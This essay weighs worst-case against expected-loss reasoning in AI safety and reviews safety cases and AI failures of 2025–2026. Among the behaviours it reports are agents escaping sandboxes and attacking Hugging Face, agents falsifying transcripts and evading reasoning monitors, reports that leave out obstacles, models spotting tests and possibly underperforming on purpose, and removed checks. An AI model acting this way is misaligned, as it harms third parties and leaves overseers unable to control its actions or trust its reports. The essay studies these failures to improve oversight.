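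His example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. A unique password is enough to stop a thief who has broken into one site from using what he finds there on another. A person with 100 accounts and 40 random bits in each password would have to memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords alone. The person would also have to remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1) ways to match them, which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The total is about 4,525 bits, equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Writing the passwords down would avoid this, but another common rule forbids it.

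Herley adds that people easily miss such contradictions. Someone who wrongly believes every item on a list is necessary will tend to assume the whole list is achievable, because nothing can be both necessary and impossible.

Pessimists about superintelligence tend to argue that nobody should build it because nobody can meet all the safety requirements. This follows only if each requirement is necessary. For example, having a person approve every action an AI takes might be enough to stop it from doing harm, and letting an AI respond within a millisecond might be enough to stop certain cyberattacks. No AI can do both, so before concluding that AI can't be safe, a designer should ask whether a less demanding measure would deal with either danger. Since no observation can show that a requirement is unnecessary, the search for alternatives has to start with somebody doubting the requirements.

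### An invented decision

Worst-case reasoning can support opposite decisions, as an example with made-up numbers shows. A company has built an AI that designs medicines. It can release the AI now or hold it back for a year of checks, which would find any serious fault. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| What is the case | Probability | Loss if released now | Loss if held back |
|---|---|---|---|
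| Nothing unusual | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| A fault in the AI would harm some patients | 9% | 100 | 5 |
| An epidemic begins that the AI could have stopped | 0.9% | 0 | 300 |
| A fault would let the AI escape all control | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 |

One way to decide is to choose the option with the smallest worst loss. If the company considers only the first two rows, the worst loss is 100 for releasing the AI and 5 for holding it back, so it holds the AI back. Adding the epidemic raises the worst loss from holding back to 300, so the company releases the AI. If loss of control is then added, the worst loss from releasing the AI rises to 1,000, and the company goes back to holding it back. This method ignores probabilities, so anyone who can add or remove a row can get the decision they want.

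The other way is to multiply each loss by its probability and choose the option with the smaller total. With all four rows, releasing the AI has an expected loss of 9 + 1 = 10. Holding it back has an expected loss of about 7.7, of which 2.7 comes from the epidemic. The company would also hold the AI back if it considered only the first two rows (9.1 against 5) or the first three (9.0 against 7.7). Adding an improbable row changes the totals a little but not the decision.

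Expected loss has its own weakness, because someone has to supply the probabilities. If the chance of an epidemic is 2% instead of 0.9%, with the chance of an uneventful year reduced to match, holding the AI back has an expected loss of 10.9 and releasing it is better. A large enough loss can also dominate the calculation. If the loss from escape from control is a million units instead of 1,000, releasing the AI has an expected loss of 1,009, nearly all of it from an outcome to which the company gave a one in 1,000 chance. The same happens with human extinction, so switching from worst losses to expected losses doesn't settle the argument.

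Security engineers make worst-case decisions all the time and still release products, because they use a threat model to settle which attacks a design must withstand before they judge it. They can also reduce the number of possible attacks by building something simpler. In MIRI's second dialogue on the security mindset, Coral says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code with the same care.

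A critic of the dialogue pointed to Qubes, an operating system that gives up less. It runs programs in separate compartments so that a flaw in one shouldn't affect the others. To a first approximation, only the part that separates the compartments has to be exactly right.

### Losses that a firm can live with

Most companies don't try to withstand every attack, even on systems that handle money. A reader of the dialogue who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked why this is a mistake. At least some identity thieves probably have most people's credit card details, but few people know anyone who has lost more than $1,000, and banks can reimburse the money. A bank would go out of business if its fraud losses were 100 times higher, but it considers that unlikely and buys moderate protection. The reader concluded that treating every flaw as dangerous might be right for the designers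 of a single program, but not for an industry deciding where to spend its money.

Another reader replied that if he noticed many small holes in his security, he would worry that they might unexpectedly grow. Past losses are a fair guide to future ones only as long as thieves don't find a better way to steal.

Coral partly agrees with the consultant. If a program isn't connected to the internet, doesn't handle money or valuable data and can't injure anyone, she thinks it is probably best to fix bugs as they appear. The product in the dialogue is a fleet of "merchant drones" that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Coral asks whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's money each day, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether staff check paper receipts every evening. Under those conditions, the losses from a security failure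 would be limited and someone would soon notice it, but Amber, who has invested in the drones, says the conditions aren't met.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to AI training. He was responding to a critic who said that OpenAI should train its agents only if it could guarantee that they would not interfere with other businesses. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage and did so. He thinks the situation could be very different if the damage had no limit, for example if the agents might wreck the internet. A company can treat limited losses as banks treat fraud, but no insurer could compensate people for an AI takeover.

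### The cost in time

Careful design is also slow. Coral expects a secure version of a new kind of system to take at least two years or 50% longer than an insecure one, whichever is less. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. She calls even this a very optimistic lower bound. Amber hopes that careful programmers might finish first because their work is cleaner. Coral answers that anyone who finds a fast way to do something carefully can do it even faster carelessly.

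Rohin Shah raised this concern in his discussion with MIRI's defenders. He considered it an empirical question whether people have time to develop a design that stays safe however suddenly AI improves. If AI could help prevent other catastrophes, delaying it might also lead to deaths. He thought the world might agree not to build advanced AI if everyone believed it would probably kill them. But he considered agreement quite infeasible if everything people knew suggested that a design would work, and the only objection was that it could fail if it turned out to be more powerful than intended.

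In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The stricter security caused "significant costs and delays", and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These precautions were expensive but did not lead to paralysis, since smaller training runs continued. However, OpenAI was not trying to meet Yudkowsky's standard.

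### Why a little caution may not help

Yudkowsky doubts that adding some caution to a careless project achieves much. In the dialogue, Mr. Topaz, the head of the drone company, plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. When Amber asks whether he has considered that people might trick the drones into handing out money, he says that of course nobody will program them to do that. He does worry that a competitor might launch first and misuse the drones, another fear that encourages people to hurry.

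Amber thinks even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worthwhile. Coral replies that success often follows a logistic curve. If x is the logarithm of the odds of success, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−x), which is almost flat when success is very unlikely and steep in the middle. Good advice multiplies the odds, so its value depends on where a project starts. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If her advice makes his odds five times better, his chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47% and a 50% chance to 83%.

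She therefore refuses to recommend a few cheap measures. She says that designers can't add security to a finished system. She also says that someone with the security mindset has to be at least a co-founder, because an outside adviser would lose too many arguments. She would prefer a different company with a different leader, but doubts that Amber or the average investor could recognise the right person.

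The curve is mathematically sound, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds, for which Coral offers little evidence. One critic asked whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged Topaz and his project really has a 15% chance of success. That possibility alone gives him a 0.15% chance, 1,500 times what she allows him. Her advice would then add about 0.3 percentage points to his overall chance, because it would raise the 15% to 47% in the one case in 100 where she is wrong. That gain is still small, but it is about 800 times the benefit she calculated.

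Coral does warn Amber against assuming that a discouraging argument is false just because she can't win if it is true. Someone who does this repeatedly ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist. But allowing for a 1% chance of being wrong is very different from assuming one is wrong.

Some companies have also learned security late. The same critic mentioned PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, a problem its founders had not expected. Another reader described a medical equipment manufacturer that put one of its developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could tell good consultants from bad ones and hire real professionals. Both companies survived long enough to learn, which Yudkowsky doubts will be possible with a superintelligence.

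Readers also suggested putting a test version of the drones in a sealed environment and paying people to break it. One proposed $10 million for each hole. People would then search seriously for flaws in the design, even if Topaz had no special talent for finding them. Somebody replied that such schemes often fail because the person in charge refuses to pay for flaws that don't look important, and Topaz would probably refuse too.

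### Declining to build one thing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion that critics consider absurd, at least for superintelligence, which they want governments to ban. They don't regard a ban as paralysis. A hospital that refuses to give an untested drug to all its patients at once is still treating them. Under a ban, people could still use and study weaker AI and carry on with everything else. They could also build a superintelligence later, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction.

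This answers only part of Sunstein's objection, because banning superintelligence also has victims, such as patients who die of diseases it might have cured, and the harm to them is irreversible too. A defender of the ban has to argue that these losses are smaller or less likely than the disaster, which means comparing probabilities. The ban's supporters also need to say what evidence would end it. If no evidence could, they are asking for a permanent ban rather than a delay, and Schneier's complaint about proving nightmares impossible applies.

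AI companies have accepted a narrower refusal. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, "unless and until it can be done safely." OpenAI would still develop other AI. How definite its refusal is depends on its standard for "safely", and a safety case is one way to make that standard explicit.

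### An argument that others can attack

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers in other industries have long used safety cases to decide whether a dangerous system may operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies building the most capable models use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. "Safe enough" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a model can pass even if it could conceivably fail.

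Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It followed the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in defining a safety case as a valid and comprehensible argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment." Anthropic thought the mathematical guarantees sought by proponents of guaranteed safe AI were probably infeasible for at least some systems. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

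A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a series of training runs, the main claim might be that the AI will not damage computers outside its sandbox, a sealed-off part of the company's network. The threat model assumes that the AI is no better at hacking than the models that have already attacked the sandbox in tests, and that no employee helps it. Two supporting claims are that the AI escapes in at most one run in 100, and that monitors catch at least 19 out of 20 escapes before any damage occurs. If both claims are correct and the two failures are independent, at most one run in 2,000 does damage. Over 100 runs, the chance of damage is at most about 5%.

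A critic can now attack a particular step, for example by finding a way out of the sandbox or showing that the model is better at hacking than the models tested. If she shows that the monitors miss one escape in four, the limit rises to one run in 400, or about a 22% chance over 100 runs. The company then has to improve the monitors, plan fewer runs or stop.

In Herley's terms, a safety case claims that its measures are sufficient, so an accident can refute it. It does not claim that every measure is necessary. If the argument still works without a particular measure, the developers can drop that measure, so the list of precautions need not grow forever the way it does with Herley's ratchet.

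### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model before continuing it. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

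The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should also hide its step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because the model might otherwise learn to evade anyone who monitors that reasoning. They should use versions of the model from partway through training to attack its sandbox, close any gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the model's use inside the company or by the public.

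According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants several people to each have a veto that can stop a run, including the head of the research division or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically, much as Yudkowsky's AI pauses until a programmer approves its improvement. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

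By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage, and trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to go ahead.

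Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines but did not think following them all would amount to a safety case for "sufficiently advanced intelligence." He worried that OpenAI was listing risks one by one. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about ordinary paranoia, since a model might find a risk that nobody had listed. But "sufficiently advanced" is as loosely defined as Herley's "sufficiently motivated attacker." Mowshowitz also suggested giving a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, and counting an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Counting attempts would help to test a safety case, since a company that records only successful escapes may have no warning that its model is trying to escape.

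David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped write its rules for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company's culture is a bigger problem than its rules. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson expects a major loss of control over AI to do much more harm than a single meltdown, so copying the nuclear industry might not be enough. But nuclear plants and airports operate without proof that accidents are impossible, so someone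 who recommends them as a model is not asking for such proof.

A safety case is hardest to defend when a model is much more capable than the ones that tested its safeguards. OpenAI has its strongest models attack its sandboxes, but a newly trained model may be better at escaping than any of them. Developers can keep the threat model realistic by limiting how far each new model's capabilities exceed those already tested.

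InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal of this kind, made in late 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each one. They argue that even a fully aligned AI could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

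They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that, on average, gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and lower numbers are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at escaping from a sandbox while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

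## What AI failures of 2025 and 2026 show about testing

People who favor building AI systems, testing them and correcting their faults expect dangerous failures to appear while they are still small enough to fix. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies found and fixed many faults in their models this way. They also learned, sometimes only after their models had attacked other companies, that some of their tests rested on false assumptions.

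### Ten known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that developers can correct a fault once they know about it. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, chose ten faults, such as deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to harmful requests, and had AI agents look for ways to train each one out of a small language model.

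Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests. For each test, the evaluators calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test for each fault hidden from the agents.

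The agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden tests for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which exaggerates their advantage.

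Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this as support. Once people can measure a fault, correcting it may take only days, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. But the team chose faults that already had good tests and deliberately avoided problems like the SmartVault, where people can't tell whether an answer is true. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests. The approach therefore needs several independent measures of the same fault, which nobody has for a fault that hasn't been noticed yet.

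Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. In some, the agent had built training data to imitate the test, and in others it had concealed a step that broke the rules. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each training run, and it may overlook the same problems they do.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research of this kind could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. The results could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems spot, and developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Errors are less likely to be missed when a test shows whether a fix works, as it did for these ten faults, than when people have to judge an argument.

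### A model that OpenAI kept back

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests revealed a failure. Critics of worst-case design can cite this as evidence that testing works. Pessimists can reply that this fault was visible, and that OpenAI would have released a model whose fault was better hidden.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The highlights of its system card, the developer's report of a model's test results, compare it with the earlier GPT-6 Astra and not with the withheld model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

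An outside test was more favourable. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task, a habit called reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, provided that models behave in other settings as they did in Gray Swan's test.

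### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of the period happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolation to contain them. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

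Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

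Nobody had told the agents to do this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with no honest way to succeed kept searching until they reached another company's servers. Their behaviour fits well with the claim by Yudkowsky's character Coral that optimisation matters more than the adversary.

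Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then carried on.

OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents were looking for answers, developers could put the answers out of reach and remove the impossible tasks. But if they were trying to satisfy a scorer that they had partly imagined, other tests could set off the same behaviour.

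### Eight weeks of warnings

Signs of the failure appeared weeks before July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both behaviours. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the route it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

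Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July, and announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert, and connected its agents to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of signs in the earlier weeks that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Optimists can point out that this is close to what Barak predicted, because people noticed and corrected an AI that misbehaved while it was too weak to take over. The agents failed in larger and larger ways, described their plans in plain words and did limited damage. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, and it then delayed other training runs and redesigned its isolation.

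Pessimists can point to the repair in early July, which was ordinary paranoia in Yudkowsky's sense. The security team blocked a known route and assumed agents would not find another, and the repair lasted about a day. People at OpenAI had also seen the message board in May, but those in charge of the July response did not see its significance. Similarly, the warnings about Chernobyl were never turned into a number on a display.

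Both readings fit the dates. OpenAI shut down the model 60 days after its first known internet access. At that speed, a company could make 24 such corrections in four years, which is plenty for improving successive models through iteration. But the attack took three days, so a company that needs 60 days to correct a fault has to rely on an AI being unable to do anything irreversible in three days.

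The incident also began before any release, while OpenAI was testing an internal prototype that it never intended to sell. Defenders of iterative development usually imagine a company learning from the use of a released product, but in this case the testing itself was dangerous.

### An outlier, or what a search finds

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is average-case reasoning, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a combination that is rare for one agent may be likely to occur somewhere among so many. Once an agent had found a way out, it told the others, much as attackers copy an attack that has got through a filter. Quintin Pope's argument that training lacks an adaptive opponent doesn't cover a group of agents that share what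 they learn.

Sharing also meant that the tests were not independent, as the 3/n rule requires.

OpenAI's better defence is that customers use its models with more safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when run with the instructions and tools used in its products. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this kind of attack, and a fair test of a safeguard needs an attack that its designers have not seen.

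OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model. As training went on, agents had cheated in more elaborate ways and shared more with one another, and in some cases they had earned rewards for it. Pope had advised against rewarding an AI for bad actions. OpenAI had been trying to follow that advice and found out only afterwards that it had failed to.

METR's findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days on site and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs that its own graders and monitors read. If agents learn to change those logs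 as well, developers will lose the evidence that investigations like this one depend on.

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate why the models acted as they did in the worst ones.

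The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been spread randomly across the runs, they would have affected about 18. Either some tasks provoke such actions, or one such action makes another more likely in the same run. A tester who had stopped after ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing none.

### Models that recognise a test

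The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens a clean result because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see only one failure in 10,000 tests. If they run a million tests without a failure, only 100,000 of those are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is about three in 100,000 instead of three in a million. If the model recognises every test, the results set no upper limit. The testers can't correct for this unless they know which tests the model recognised.

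Models' awareness that they are being tested has risen quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reported rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Apollo studied such models with OpenAI in 2025, and some of them searched for the program that would grade them or reasoned about what it would reward.

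Apollo and OpenAI also tried to train models not to scheme by having them read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Techopedia's *OpenAI Battles AI Scheming, but Experts See Gaps* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But covert actions became more common when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and rarer when they strengthened it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test.

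In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to influence its choices. An AI investigator looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal workings, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). These figures and Hobbhahn's come from different methods, so they do not form a single trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

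A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, tested the line on a single task, and calls the results very tentative.

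The author also nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2's account of its work seemed so honest that the flagged attempts looked like mistakes by the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers given in that account were not the ones used in its code.

Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on this author's wider set of tasks, while Gray Swan reported 4.1% for the same model. The rate depends heavily on the tasks, so either number could mislead a buyer who took it for a property of the model.

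### When awareness makes a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Critics and defenders of testing both tend to assume the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched.

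The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI reads. If they mistook a genuine warning for a planted one, they had a reason to ignore it.

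This could have been a coincidence, so Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose improved their results considerably, and telling them a wrong one made their results considerably worse. Fable 5.2, however, seemed to change its behaviour after a general remark about a benchmark, so the effect may vary between models. The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample.

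The result weakens a common pessimistic argument. Mowshowitz reads GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. They may well do so, but their errors won't necessarily always favour the model. Even so, a measurement that can be off by 37 points in an unexpected direction is a poor basis for a safety case.

In 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, the six models also said they were being evaluated, compared with 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests. So a model may mistake real work for a test, and it might then take risks that would be harmless in a test.

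### More realistic tests and outside assessors

Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model take over partway through. These conversations cover what users ask for and look much less like a test. But if the model calls a tool, the developers have to simulate the tool's reply, and Infobae reports that inconsistent replies can reveal the simulation. OpenAI also found that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

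Another method is to have AI agents hunt for faults as an attacker would. These agents found that OpenAI models had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and made up data without telling the user. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* explains that such a search can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs in real use. A more capable model might also hide faults from the auditors.

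Outsiders have begun to check the tests themselves. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its staff would spend six weeks at the company studying how well its alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists:

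- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An observer could refute any of these claims by finding a counterexample, as Herley asks of security claims. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

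Two groups of testers can also estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose OpenAI finds 40 faults and the outsiders find 30, with 20 on both lists. The outsiders found half of OpenAI's 40, so their 30 may be about half of all the faults, which would make the total about 60. Together the groups found 50, so about ten would remain. The method assumes that the groups search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, so the estimate would still be 60 if a model could hide ten more faults from everybody.

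### Systems more capable than their testers

Developers don't treat clean tests as proof of safety. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to avoid closer monitoring. Anthropic therefore wants to keep several separate arguments for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

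*OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) relays an Axios report that some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed keeping unreleased models inside the company, or even pausing their training.

The low rating may be correct for current models. People eventually found every failure described here, and they could usually read the model's reasoning when they did. None of these cases shows how a system much more capable than its testers would behave. Optimists can extrapolate from the record of faults caught and corrected, and pessimists from the rise in evaluation awareness, but both are guessing about systems unlike those that produced the data. OpenAI itself warns that good reasons to trust one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

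Researchers can imitate the situation by having a weak model examine a stronger one while people who know the right answers score the results. But in such an experiment, those people still understand the task better than either model does.
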